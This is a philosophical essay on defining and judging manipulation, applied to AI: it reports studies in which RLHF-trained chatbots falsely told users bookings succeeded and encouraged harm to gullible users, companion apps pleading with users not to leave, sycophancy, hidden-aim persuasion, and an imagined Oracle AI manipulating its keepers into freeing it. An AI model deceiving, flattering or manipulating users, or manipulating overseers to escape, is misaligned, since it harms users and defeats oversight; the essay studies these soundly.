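Perhaps we can judge whether an influence is wrong without settling what manipulation is. Anne Barnhill suggests that applied ethics often needs only to find the specific feature that makes people complain of manipulation, and then ask whether influence with that feature is a problem. For example, a psychiatrist might advertise to people he suspects are depressed, choosing the hour when he expects them to feel worst. Critics can judge whether that timing is acceptable without deciding whether the advertisement is hidden influence or trickery. Sunstein's proposed legal right against manipulation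 similarly needs only an approximate definition of the forms that governments should regulate.

Barnhill's approach is less drastic than Cohen's scepticism because it still allows definite verdicts. But it works best once someone has noticed a tactic and complained about it. A company training its sales staff needs a way to recognise tactics that nobody has complained about yet. Features that are innocent separately can also be objectionable together. Owen may quote Rosa a monthly payment, and he may change the subject, but he shouldn't change the subject every time she asks about the total.

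### Harm, autonomy and character

If harm is what makes manipulation wrong, we hardly need to define manipulation, because we can look at whether the target was harmed. Sunstein gives a more sophisticated welfare argument. People usually know more about their own lives than outsiders do, so a choice a manipulator makes for them is likely to be worse than their own.

This is a good reason for a general presumption against manipulation, especially since manipulators are likely to overestimate how well they understand other people. But it doesn't explain what is wrong with manipulation when the manipulator does know better, as Irving may when he lies to keep Tonya from going back to an abusive partner. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few, if any, philosophers think that manipulation is wrong only because it harms its target.

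A more popular explanation is that manipulation undermines autonomy. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a course that gives her more career options and makes her better at reflecting on her own choices. A defender can reply that the teacher reduces the student's autonomy for a while but increases it in the long run. This would explain why persuading her would have been better, even if the teacher was right to get her onto the course.

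Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that the duty not to manipulate has relatively little to do with the value of autonomy, first because manipulators don't take away their targets' ability to choose, and usually rely on it. Irving, for example, needs Tonya to turn the job down herself. But a robber also needs his victim to decide to hand over the wallet, and it would be odd to conclude that robbery leaves the victim's autonomy untouched. Autonomy seems to require more than making a choice. The encyclopedia suggests that false beliefs reduce it by making people less able to achieve the ends they have chosen. If Irving tells Tonya the wrong salary, she can still reason from her own values, but doing so no longer helps her get the life she wants.

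Buss's other argument is harder to answer. She argues that an autonomous person could rationally accept some manipulation, because some of it is harmless and even valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which often involves behaviour that we could fairly call manipulative. Two people who are falling in love may hide their nerves, arrange to meet "by chance" and wait a day before answering a message, and neither would want to forbid this.

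A defender of the autonomy explanation can reply that manipulation isn't wrongful if an autonomous person would accept it. This seems right, but it makes the explanation harder to use. Someone who enjoys a little calculated mystery may still be furious to learn that her admirer invented a rival to make her jealous. To know whether he was doing wrong, he would have had to know whether she would accept the tactic, and asking her would have made it stop working.

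Marcia Baron looks instead at the manipulator's character. Her 2003 paper describes manipulativeness as a vice in Aristotle's sense, in which someone goes too far in how much, how, when and for what ends they try to influence others. The opposite vice is doing too little, as when a host lets a drunk guest drive home without trying to stop him. Baron's account may explain why we call both trickery and pressure manipulative, since both can come from being too determined to get one's way.

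The encyclopedia objects that Baron's account of manipulativeness as the vice of trying too hard to influence others isn't specific enough. Someone who keeps giving a person sound arguments after she has asked him to stop is trying too hard to influence her, but he isn't manipulating her. Baron can exclude this case by adding her claim elsewhere, quoted by Cohen, that manipulativeness reflects a failure to see others as rational or impatience at having to treat them that way. But then the explanation depends on respect for rational agency, and calling manipulativeness a vice adds little to it.

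Baron's account can help people examine themselves, because "am I too determined to get my way?" is a question Irving could answer honestly. It is less useful for judging a single act, since a normally considerate friend can send one manipulative message.

### Is manipulation wrong only when it violates some other right?

Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, rejects the idea that manipulation has its own kind of wrongness. She says most philosophers think wrongful manipulation is wrong because it impairs, circumvents or non-rationally influences the target's practical reasoning. Her opposing "Reductive View" is that manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right against interference.

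Parmer's unpublished reply, *Manipulation in Work and Play* (2024), describes the cases Gibert relies on. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe, and the opponent starts taking foolish risks. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first, so that the sweaters seem cheap and he will pay more for them. A negotiator exploits a hostage taker's fragile masculinity to get him to surrender. Gibert thinks all three make someone reason worse but none wrongs anyone.

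Parmer answers that locking up the hostage taker doesn't wrong him either, even though locking people up is wrong by default. He also doubts that the other cases are as innocent as Gibert thinks, since sports penalise some kinds of gamesmanship. He argues that even where we accept manipulation, players may have given up their claim against it by joining the game, as boxers give up their claim not to be hit.

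Gibert objects that if players had really given up this claim, any interference with their reasoning would be acceptable, yet it would be wrong, for example, to shame a negotiator by bringing up sensitive information about him. Parmer replies that this would violate the negotiator's privacy, which he never gave up. The reply works well for games and negotiations between professionals. It works less well for the saleswoman, because a customer who doesn't know that shops order their displays this way can hardly have agreed to it by walking in. Her trick would support Gibert if it weren't even slightly wrong, but many customers would feel at least mildly cheated if they found out.

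Gibert's view has more difficulty with cases that are clearly wrong but violate no obvious right. In one of her examples, Molly wants to date Tom, who isn't tall. She truthfully tells him that her friend Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested in him. Gibert says that Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer calls this ad hoc, because Gibert has no general theory of such rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that we should have independent reason to believe in the rights she uses, and refers readers to Renzo, who has also criticised her view.

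Emotional blackmail seems an even harder case for Gibert. Irving is free to end his friendship with Tonya and to tell her that he will. If he wrongs her by using that threat to stop her from taking the job, it is difficult to name the right he infringes without calling it a right against being manipulated.

If we accepted Gibert's view, we would no longer have to argue about how to define manipulation, but we would have to argue about which rights people have. Parmer adds that we would also have to explain why so many people complain of being manipulated if, on this view, their complaint is always about something else.

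### Does the distinction depend on a mistake about free will?

Steven Byrnes works on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. He would like to build an AI that gives people good counsel without manipulating them. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he argues that nobody has a principled way to distinguish good counsel from manipulation, because our everyday idea of manipulation assumes something false about free will.

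Byrnes describes the idea that a person's actions begin in her will, which nothing earlier causes. If Bob deceives Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the action back to Bob's will and say that Bob manipulated him. But what people want always has earlier causes, including their biology, their circumstances and what others have told them. Byrnes thinks that whether we call an influence "manipulation" depends partly on whether we like it, which is why a book is titled *How to Win Friends and Influence People* rather than *How to Win Friends and Manipulate People*.

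Byrnes considers several replacements. One is that an AI manipulates people when it changes what they would have wanted without it, but telling someone a plain fact can do that. Another is to ask what a person would conclude after unlimited reflection, but he isn't sure that this has a definite answer, or that the person would stay sane. A third is to want an AI that doesn't care what people end up believing or wanting. He rejects this because nobody can explain a difficult idea well without caring whether the listener understands it.

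His diagnosis doesn't seem right about Bob and Ahmed. Bob deliberately gave Ahmed a false belief about the button, and we can object to that without supposing that Ahmed's will has no causes. The trickery account and Renzo's account don't need that supposition either, since a belief can be false and a person can respond badly to her reasons even if everything has a cause.

Byrnes has a better case when an influence changes what someone wants without any falsehood. Suppose an older colleague spends years praising Tonya whenever she puts her work before her friends, and she comes to care mostly about work. He did her a favour by her new values, which she endorses, but harmed her by her old ones. To call him a mentor or a manipulator, we have to decide which values to judge by, and we can't decide that from the facts about what caused what.

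A commenter on the post thinks a better definition may exist. He argues that a mind that solves a large problem by dividing it among its parts has to stop each part from taking over the others to serve its own small task. Any general intelligence must therefore already contain some working rule against manipulation. Byrnes replies that people don't really have such separate parts. Someone working out how to dry a sweater before an evening out still has in mind that she wants to look nice, and this limits what she will do to the sweater. Even if the commenter is right, a rule that keeps the parts of one mind working towards a shared goal might not help much with two people whose goals differ.

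If Byrnes is right, the lack of a clear line between manipulation and other influence matters more in some cases than in others. He accepts that people manage well with intuitions that are strictly false, such as the sense that the moon is following them home, so friends can go on telling each other not to be manipulative. He is more worried about an AI that can predict exactly how a person's wishes will respond to each thing it says. He suggests that such a system could sincerely want not to manipulate anyone and still steer people wherever it liked, describing each step to itself as helpful advice.

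## Can an AI system manipulate without intending to?

People sometimes manipulate others while sincerely wanting not to, like the well-meaning AI that Byrnes imagines. Kate Manne thinks Joan may be manipulating her relatives with extravagant presents, even if she honestly denies wanting them to feel guilty. Manne adds that people can behave manipulatively even when they consciously intend not to. One of her examples is Neal, a character in a David Foster Wallace story, who tries not to be manipulative and can't seem to help it.

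Marcia Baron thinks that pursuing an aim recklessly may be enough for manipulation, where recklessness means caring too little that the other person makes her own decisions. The manipulator need not think she is manipulating anyone, or even be aware of her aim. For example, a mother who wants her adult son home for Christmas might bring up her bad heart in every phone call. On Baron's view, she can be manipulating him even if she thinks she is only telling him her news.

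The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that manipulation shouldn't require a complicated intention. Small children and people with certain personality disorders often seem manipulative, and it would be odd for a theory to rule them out because they lack such an intention. Baron still requires an aim, though. A four-year-old who howls for sweets has one, but it is much less clear that software does.

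### Software that keeps whatever sells

Suppose an online shop uses software that writes thousands of emails about its coats, sends each one to a few hundred customers and keeps the ones that sell the most coats. After a month it is sending mostly two of them. One says, truthfully, that customers can return a coat for free within sixty days. The other says that only two coats are left in the customer's size, when the warehouse has hundreds. Nobody at the shop has read either email. If a copywriter had invented the second claim, almost everyone would call it manipulation.

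Noggle's 1996 trickery account requires the influencer to have ideals of its own, and the software has none about how many coats are left or how much customers should hurry. Renzo requires an intention to make people respond badly to their reasons, and Susser and colleagues also say that manipulators act intentionally. Klenk requires less, only an aim combined with disregard for whether the method reveals reasons. Allen Wood doesn't require the influencer to have any mental state. He describes manipulation as influence that circumvents or subverts people's rational decision-making, and he thinks that advertising as an institution can manipulate people although it has no mind.

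These differences lead to five main positions on software like the shop's. Some philosophers drop the requirement of intention. Others keep it and conclude that software can't manipulate anyone. The three positions in between are that software manipulates only in a looser sense, that indifference is enough for manipulation, and that the answer depends on how careful the designers were.

### If manipulation requires a mind

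Jessica Pepp and three colleagues discuss what is at stake in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022). Their example is Oracle AI, an imagined superintelligence that can only answer questions, a restriction meant to keep it from pursuing dangerous goals. Researchers worry that it could manipulate its keepers into setting it free, perhaps by getting one of them to love it. But superintelligence is defined by ability, so a superintelligent system may or may not have intentions or other mental states. If manipulation requires intentions and Oracle AI has none, then it doesn't manipulate its keeper, even if the keeper falls in love with it and sets it free.

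A defender can consistently say that the keeper suffered something just as bad as manipulation, for which we need another word. But the keeper seems to have a lot in common with someone used by a human seducer, and we call that person manipulated.

Sven Nyholm suggests a compromise in the same volume. He thinks no current technology is the kind of agent we can hold responsible for a vice like manipulativeness. But just as a robot's face can make emotion-like expressions without the robot feeling anything, a technology can treat people in a "manipulation-like" way. It can also belong to a team of humans and machines that manipulates people. A robot designed to seem in love with its owner might do both.

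Pepp and colleagues consider a similar idea, that calling machines manipulative is loose but useful, like saying that a thermometer "tells" us the temperature. It might help us predict what a system will do, criticise its developers or decide how to regulate it. The encyclopedia credits them with this view, but they present it as one of three options and prefer a concept of manipulation that doesn't require intention.

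The compromise avoids a dispute about machine minds, but it doesn't specify which of the shop's emails is manipulation-like. If it is the one that gives customers a false belief, then the email qualifies because of its effect on customers, and "manipulation-like" is a cautious name for manipulation without intention.

### Indifference and negligence

Software seems to fit Klenk's definition easily, since it can't care about anyone's reasons. But this makes the definition too broad. The line about free returns is true and useful, but the software kept it only because it sold coats, so both emails count as manipulative, as the shop assistant's remark about the suitcase guarantee did.

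In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), Klenk questions his earlier argument that technology's inability to care about our reasons supports calling it manipulative. He now thinks this inability might instead mean that technology isn't the kind of thing that can be manipulative or non-manipulative, much as we don't call a stone careless for not caring about our reasons.

We could instead say that the shop's software is manipulative because the people who set it up didn't take enough care to stop it from sending false claims. This is a sensible way to decide whom to blame, but it has an odd result as a definition. If a second shop tested its software thoroughly and the same line slipped through, its customers would receive the same false email but wouldn't have been manipulated. We don't define contamination this way. A meal can be contaminated even though the kitchen took every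 reasonable precaution, and whether the kitchen was negligent is a separate question.

### Starting from the target

Accounts like Wood's define manipulation only in terms of the influence, so they apply easily to software, but they seem to include too much. Pepp and colleagues imagine Jane, who is superstitious about stepping on cracks in the pavement. She mistakes a thin streak of mud for a crack and feels a pang of fear. The mud has given her a false belief and an unwarranted emotion, but it would be silly to say that the mud manipulated her.

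They propose a further condition to exclude the mud. Behavior by a person, animal, institution or machine counts as manipulation only if its tendency to influence people in the relevant way helps explain why it happens. The mud frightens superstitious people, but that isn't why it looks like a crack. Joan gives extravagant presents partly because they tend to make neglectful relatives feel guilty, whether or not she knows it. And the shop's software keeps sending the false email because the false belief sells coats.

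The condition is only a necessary one, so they combine it with an account of which influences are bad, such as Barnhill's, where an influence is bad if it produces faulty beliefs, desires or emotions. Both emails stay in use because they sell, but the combined account separates them because the one about free returns doesn't leave anyone with a false belief. The account does cover some strange cases, such as a cuckoo chick's begging calls, which exist because they get a smaller bird to keep feeding a chick that isn't its own. But biologists do call this manipulation, and we can accept that without blaming the chick.

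Klenk also focuses on the target. On his account, someone's behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. Iago wronged Othello by being negligent about his reasons, and this wrong explains why Othello came to believe that Desdemona was unfaithful. If a bad dream had given him the same belief, the result would have been tragic, but not manipulation. If Iago had turned out to be an android, Othello would have been just as much a victim.

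The phrase "in the right way" matters because injustice can be a distant cause. In a case from the philosopher David Enoch, a kidnapper locks a woman in a cellar that contains almost nothing but a piano, and she comes to love playing it. An injustice led to her love of the piano, but nobody manipulated her into it.

Klenk is right that Othello's complaint doesn't depend on what Iago is made of. But injustice also explains behavior in cases that aren't manipulation. When Rosa hands her purse to a robber with a gun, an injustice explains what she does, but this is a standard case of coercion. Klenk accepts a similar result about some low underpasses that are said to have kept certain groups from reaching a public beach. He concludes that the architecture manipulated them, though it seems more natural to say that it shut them out. His account also can't settle whether the shop's customers are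 manipulated until we know whether they have a right to accurate stock figures. They plausibly do, but it is much harder to say whether they have a right not to feel slightly guilty about an old coat.

### What happens when training rewards approval

Many chatbots go through a process much like the shop's. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, and training makes the kinds they approve of more likely. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) warned that, without constraints on behaviour, this gives a system an incentive to win approval by any means. For example, an authoritative tone can get people to approve wrong answers.

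In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, which were themselves language models. In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. Within a few rounds, it was telling them that the booking had succeeded, or discouraging them from going by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

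In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and they gave good ratings if it encouraged them. After training, the chatbot encouraged them. Many real people would presumably dislike such a therapist, so Williams and colleagues ran a version in which only some users gave good ratings for encouragement. The background descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist, while the other users came across as independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were in the first group, the chatbot learned to encourage them and give everyone else suitable advice.

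The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, though it improved the models' scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Since the simulated users followed instructions about how to rate, the experiment shows what this kind of training can produce but gives little evidence of how often it happens to real people.

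Later work supports the same conclusion. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3 per cent gain in sales came with 14 per cent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation. This happened even when the models were explicitly told to stay truthful. On social media, a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation, though that large increase may reflect a low starting level.

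*Machine Bullshit* (2025) borrows Frankfurt's idea of the bullshitter, as Klenk did, and reports that RLHF systematically makes what models write more indifferent to the truth. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how this training also encourages sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. According to the survey, larger models are more sycophantic because they are better at working out what a user already believes, not because they know less. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites OpenAI's own account of rolling back a version of GPT-4o in April 2025 because of sycophancy.

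### Judging an influence without reading a mind

One way to investigate whether such models intend to manipulate is to look at their reasoning. Williams and colleagues did this by letting the trained models write out their thoughts in a scratchpad that users couldn't see. Some of what the models wrote was consistent with deliberate strategy, but most of it was distorted towards justifying whatever the training had rewarded, much as Irving talks himself into thinking that Tonya deserves to feel guilty. Taken at face value, these justifications would clear the model of manipulation on any account that requires the influencer to intend to lead someone astray, but nobody knows how far to trust them.

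Klenk's test of whether the model is indifferent to users' reasons doesn't work well either. The therapist chatbot gave independent users good advice because good advice won their approval, so by that test it would be manipulating them as well as the gullible users. That seems wrong, since the advice suited the independent users.

Pepp and colleagues' condition, combined with a standard for faulty beliefs, desires and emotions, works best when an influencer's states of mind are in dispute. It implies that the chatbot manipulated the gullible users and not the others. It also distinguishes the false booking from an honest error, such as misreading a timetable and giving a user the wrong departure time. That user has a false belief, but no one's approval of the falsehood explains why the chatbot told her it. Researchers can test whether approval explains a behaviour by changing what the training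 rewards and seeing whether the behaviour disappears.

The account is still hard to apply. The standard for faulty states can't be the system's own, so the old disagreements about how much guilt or fear is appropriate return, although they hardly arise over a booking that doesn't exist. Users also can't see the training data or the thousands of emails the shop's software discarded, so they usually can't tell why they got the one they did. The company can find out and stop the software. In the first month, the shop's owner could truthfully say that she never chose to tell anyone that only two coats were left, but if a customer complains and she leaves the email running because it sells, she has chosen to tell people that.

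## When does an AI's emotional appeal become manipulation?

Anyone can go to the warehouse and count the coats to check a claim that only two are left. An emotional appeal is harder to check because it may contain no false statement. Suppose Marek, who is 45 and has smoked a packet a day since school, talks to three AI systems.

A man who smokes asks a health assistant whether it is still worth quitting. It replies that smoking destroys the tiny air sacs in the lungs, that they don't grow back, and that people with advanced lung disease can be too breathless to dress themselves. It adds that quitting now would slow the damage. The reply is accurate, and it frightens him.

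A month later Marek tells a different assistant that he has had a runny nose and a cough for three days. It replies that a cough can be the first sign of lung cancer, that doctors often find the disease too late to cure it, and that he should think about who would bring up his children. Marek lies awake planning his funeral. Each of the assistant's statements is true, but it leaves out that a cough like his is almost certainly caused by a cold.

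The next night he tells a companion app, a chatbot that people use for friendship or romance, that he is going to bed. It answers, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" The wording comes from an audit of commercial companion apps in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025).

The four accounts classify the replies as follows.

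| Is it manipulation? | Accurate warning about smoking | Alarming reply about a cold | Companion's plea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass account, strict reading | No. Marek thinks the facts over. | No. He reasons from what he reads. | No. He weighs the chatbot's supposed need against his sleep. |
| Bypass account, loose reading | Yes. The vivid detail frightens him as well as informing him. | Yes. It works largely through fear. | Yes. It works on his sympathy. |
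| Trickery account | No. His fear suits the danger. | Yes. A cold doesn't justify this much fear. | Yes, if he has no reason to feel guilty about leaving. |
| Reason-tracking account | Yes, if the system would have frightened him whether or not he was in danger. | Yes. The method ignores how much danger he is in. | Yes. The app would plead whatever his reasons for going. |
| Hidden-influence account | No. He can see that the reply is meant to warn him. | Yes, as long as he can't easily find out what it left out. | No, since the plea is open, though the app's motive may be hidden. |

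On either reading, the bypass account classifies all three replies the same way. Its defenders can say instead that manipulation subverts reason, and that only the alarming reply and the plea do this. But then they have to explain why fear of emphysema helps Marek think while fear of cancer spoils his thinking. The obvious explanation is that only the first fear suits his situation, which is the trickery account's explanation.

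The reason-tracking account has trouble with the accurate warning. Suppose the developer trained the health assistant on whether users gave up smoking, and the description of breathless patients survived training because it got them to quit. The warning would then be manipulative by Klenk's definition, like the truthful email about free returns. Renzo's version avoids this result because Marek responds properly to his reasons. Renzo's version also explains what is wrong with the alarming reply even if it gets Marek to stop smoking, since he would be doing the right thing for a bad reason.

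The hidden-influence account has the opposite trouble with the companion, because the plea is as open as the teenager's nagging for a phone.

### Does the chatbot's sadness misrepresent anything?

An emotion is fitting when its object really is the way the emotion makes it seem. Fear makes something seem dangerous, sadness makes something seem a loss, and guilt makes one's own action seem wrong. An emotion can be useful without being fitting. Marek's terror about his cold might get him to stop smoking, but the cold isn't as dangerous as it seems to him.

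The companion chatbot's plea expresses sadness, and Marek may feel pity or guilt in response. If the chatbot has no feelings, the plea misrepresents it, because it is not sad, does not need Marek, and gives him nothing to pity. Marek may know this and treat the chatbot like a character in a novel, in which case he has no false belief. But he may feel guilty anyway, and on the trickery account his guilt can still be faulty, because that account includes ideals for emotions as well as beliefs.

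If the system does have feelings, the plea could be sincere. But it could also have feelings and write "I need you" only because training rewarded replies that kept people talking. Any match between its words and its feelings would then be luck. Even real sadness might not fit the system's situation. If nothing happens in the system between Marek's messages, it doesn't spend the night alone, and it loses nothing when he goes to sleep. If the same model is talking to thousands of other people, it doesn't exist solely for him, whatever it feels.

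There is no agreed way to tell whether an AI system has feelings, so a company whose product writes "I need you" is asserting something it doesn't know to be true.

Marek's guilt is easier to judge than his pity. Pity is fitting only if something is suffering, so whether his pity is fitting depends on whether the chatbot has feelings. Guilt is fitting only if he is doing something wrong, and going to bed isn't wrong even if the chatbot will miss him. A human friend who begged him every night not to hang up might be truly sad, but Marek would still have nothing to feel guilty about. If the chatbot pleads because guilt keeps people talking, its pleading can count as manipulation on the trickery account, whether or not it has feelings.

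Misrepresenting a feeling isn't enough for manipulation, though. When a chatbot tells Marek it hopes he has a peaceful day, it may not hope for anything, but the pleasant goodbye doesn't harm him.

### What happens when people say goodbye

In their audit, De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each of six popular apps and sorted them by tactic. Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies used at least one tactic that the researchers classed as emotional manipulation, with rates from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, which focuses on mental health and belongs to a public benefit corporation, used none, so companions don't have to behave this way.

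The 37.4 per cent figure depends on a broad definition of manipulation. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, as hosts do with their guests. Replies implying that the user's departure would hurt the chatbot made up about a fifth of the manipulative ones, or roughly 8 per cent of all replies from the five apps. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random. A user who chose a possessive vampire may enjoy it when the vampire grabs his arm, and the audit can't distinguish him from a user who isn't role-playing.

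The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people talking. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion running on GPT-4, and then said goodbye as instructed. Jessie answered with an ordinary goodbye or one of five messages taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
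|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Plea not to leave, as sent to Marek | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Grabbing the user by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Offer to say "one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

These are averages for people who were told to say goodbye. The experiment shows that the messages draw replies, but it is weak evidence that they can keep awake someone who wants to sleep.

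Questionnaires suggested that the offer to say one more thing worked by making people curious, and that anger made people send more messages but not stay longer. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effects. The researchers had doubted that guilt would matter much after a single short chat, but it may matter more to someone who has confided in a companion for a year. Bengio and colleagues cite several studies in which AI products optimised for engagement, including some companions, fostered psychological dependence.

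Politeness may matter too. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three quarters of them the participant said again that they were leaving. Among those who had received the plea, 54 per cent answered courteously and 21 per cent objected to it.

These results fit the trickery account poorly. Anger at a chatbot that tries to keep a user from leaving seems entirely fitting, so defenders of the account can't attribute the extra messages from angry users to a faulty emotion. They can claim only that Jessie's message was the kind meant to produce one. The account had the same difficulty with Klenk's politician, who makes sexist remarks because outrage wins him votes.

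The results give some support to the hidden-influence account, but only for messages that appeal to curiosity. In a later experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the exchanges and rated all five messages as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. The plea made people more inclined to stop using the app (70 points out of 100, against 46 for the neutral goodbye), but the offer to say one more thing did not (43 points). According to an August 2026 abstract of the research for the HBS AI Institute's webinar series *The Prompt*, curiosity is less likely to keep people in the conversation when they perceive an intention to manipulate them. The offer therefore seems to depend partly on people not recognizing the manipulation, whereas the plea gets replies even from people who find it creepy.

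### Can anyone spot an unfair appeal from the words alone?

Shen and colleagues' study of hidden aims produced the PUPPET dataset. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging five to ten messages with GPT-4o. In four of the six groups, GPT-4o had a hidden aim, either harmful or beneficial, and instructions to use manipulative tactics.

Ratings moved by nearly 16 points on average, but this figure counts movement in both directions and includes the two groups without a hidden aim, so it doesn't measure the effect of manipulation. A harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that someone would move towards the harmful belief, which is a better guide to that effect. The second rating came straight after the conversation, so the study didn't measure how long the changes lasted.

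Their list of tactics shows how hard it is to distinguish the replies to Marek by their wording. One tactic is to tell a specific, emotionally vivid story to persuade someone to act, which a health assistant would do by truthfully describing one patient's last years. Another is to stress a danger to cause fear "that biases decisions". The alarming reply fits this description and the accurate warning doesn't, but only someone who knows about coughs and smoking could tell them apart. Two trained annotators who labelled the tactics in 98 of the chatbot's messages chose the same label only 55 per cent of the time.

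Belief change isn't a good test of manipulation either. The only automated score that rose with it was a general rating of persuasiveness, and only weakly (a correlation of 0.14). Even a score that predicted belief change perfectly would not identify manipulation, since a good warning about smoking ought to change a smoker's mind.

Some of the same researchers then tried to expose manipulation as it happened. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as steering people who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. About half the participants used an interface called DISARM, which warned them after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then labelled replies as emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and users could click to see the phrase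 in question, how it might be influencing them and what aim it served.

People with the interface moved 3.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, 78 per cent less than the 15.3 points for people without it. They also trusted the chatbot's intentions less, rating them 3.5 out of 7 instead of 5.0. The 78 per cent reduction is larger than the one in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, where showing people a campaign chatbot's instructions halved its effect, though the chatbots and topics differed.

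The chatbot wrote a plan before each reply, choosing at most one tactic and one aim, and the interface took its labels from that plan rather than from the conversation. Smith and colleagues had first tried to classify the text. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier agreed with them barely more often than chance. Users of a real companion app can't see such a plan, and there may not be one.

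The experiment also had no honest chatbot for comparison, so it doesn't show how people would treat an accurate warning with the same label. The label "Emotional pressure" could easily appear under an accurate description of emphysema, and a smoker who had learned to distrust the label might dismiss a warning he needed. Smith and colleagues say they can't tell which part of the interface helped, or whether the protection would last beyond one session.

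### Which account separates the replies?

The trickery account best separates the accurate warning from the alarming reply and the companion's plea. On this account, an assistant may frighten Marek as much as his smoking justifies, but frightening him that much about a cold would be manipulative. As with the shop's emails, someone other than the system has to set the standard, but this isn't very difficult for health fears. A developer could ask users before and after a conversation how likely they think they are to have cancer, and have doctors compare the answers with the real risk.

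The plea is harder to test this way, because no doctor can say what a chatbot feels. But a developer can find out whether users feel guilty about logging off, and whether the app sends the plea because it keeps them online.

The account would be less helpful in judging a companion that really did suffer. Suppose it truthfully told Marek every night that it would be miserable until he came back, and he stayed up until two because he felt sorry for it. His pity would be fitting, and he might have no false beliefs about the companion. He could still complain that it was using its misery to control how he spent his evenings, and the company would have to explain why it had built a companion that suffers whenever a customer leaves.

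## Is it manipulation to tailor true arguments to a person?

A chatbot can influence people by learning what they care about and giving them true arguments to match. Suppose a city is about to vote on charging drivers 8 euros a day to enter the centre. Marta's son has asthma, and the charge would make the air cleaner at his school, which is on a busy road. Marta also drives into the centre at five every morning to clean offices, because the buses don't run that early. She assumes the charge would apply only during the day, but it would start at 4 a.m., so it would cost her about 160 euros a month. A chatbot has information about her son and her job from earlier conversations with her.

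If Marta asks the system what the vote means for her, it could tailor its answer for relevance by mentioning the air at the school and the 160 euros and skipping the effect on hotel bookings. A campaign for the charge might instead have the system tailor for effect, by predicting which true arguments are most likely to win Marta's vote and giving her those. Both approaches could produce the same sentence about the school, since relevant arguments are often effective too. But the hours of the charge matter a great deal to Marta, and the system is guilty of selective omission if it leaves them out because they might turn her against the charge.

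Tailoring true arguments to make them relevant to a person seems harmless, and good advisers do it all the time. Marta may not realise how much the system remembers about her, but Susser and colleagues count hidden influence as manipulation only if it exploits a weakness, and caring about a child's lungs is not a weakness.

The accounts disagree about tailoring for effect. Under the bypass account it is not manipulation, because Marta can assess the argument about the school for herself. Nor is it manipulation under the trickery account, provided that the argument leads her to give clean air no more weight than it deserves. By Klenk's definition it is manipulation, because the system would have used any other argument that worked equally well. That verdict is as hard to believe here as it was about the shop assistant and his guarantee. If the argument is good and Marta also hears about the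 hours, the campaign's prediction that the argument would move her does her no harm.

Selective omission is much easier to call manipulation. On the trickery account, the system keeps Marta from attending to something relevant, as Noggle's charity does when it doesn't mention its overheads. On Renzo's account, the campaign arranges for her efforts to respond to her reasons to go wrong. The bypass account has more trouble, since Marta thinks carefully about everything she reads. Its defenders have to say that a misleading selection of evidence subverts her reason.

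### Anna and Bob

The campaign presumably knows that the hours are a good reason for Marta to vote no. A persuader might instead withhold a fact because she thinks the other person would mistake it for a good reason. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey 2023) discusses such a case. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, is talking with Bob about the ethics of abortion. She knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably count against her position. She deliberately doesn't mention them because she thinks he would be wrong to do so.

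Breakey calls this rational manipulation and defines it by five conditions. Anna aims to persuade Bob of something. She sincerely believes that it is true and that good reasons support it. She knows of some true information that he might treat as important evidence against it. She deliberately withholds that information for fear that it will mislead him. And Bob has no compelling reason to expect her to withhold it. Gorin's candidate Green also wins people over with sound arguments, but she hides her priorities, whereas Anna hides only a piece of evidence.

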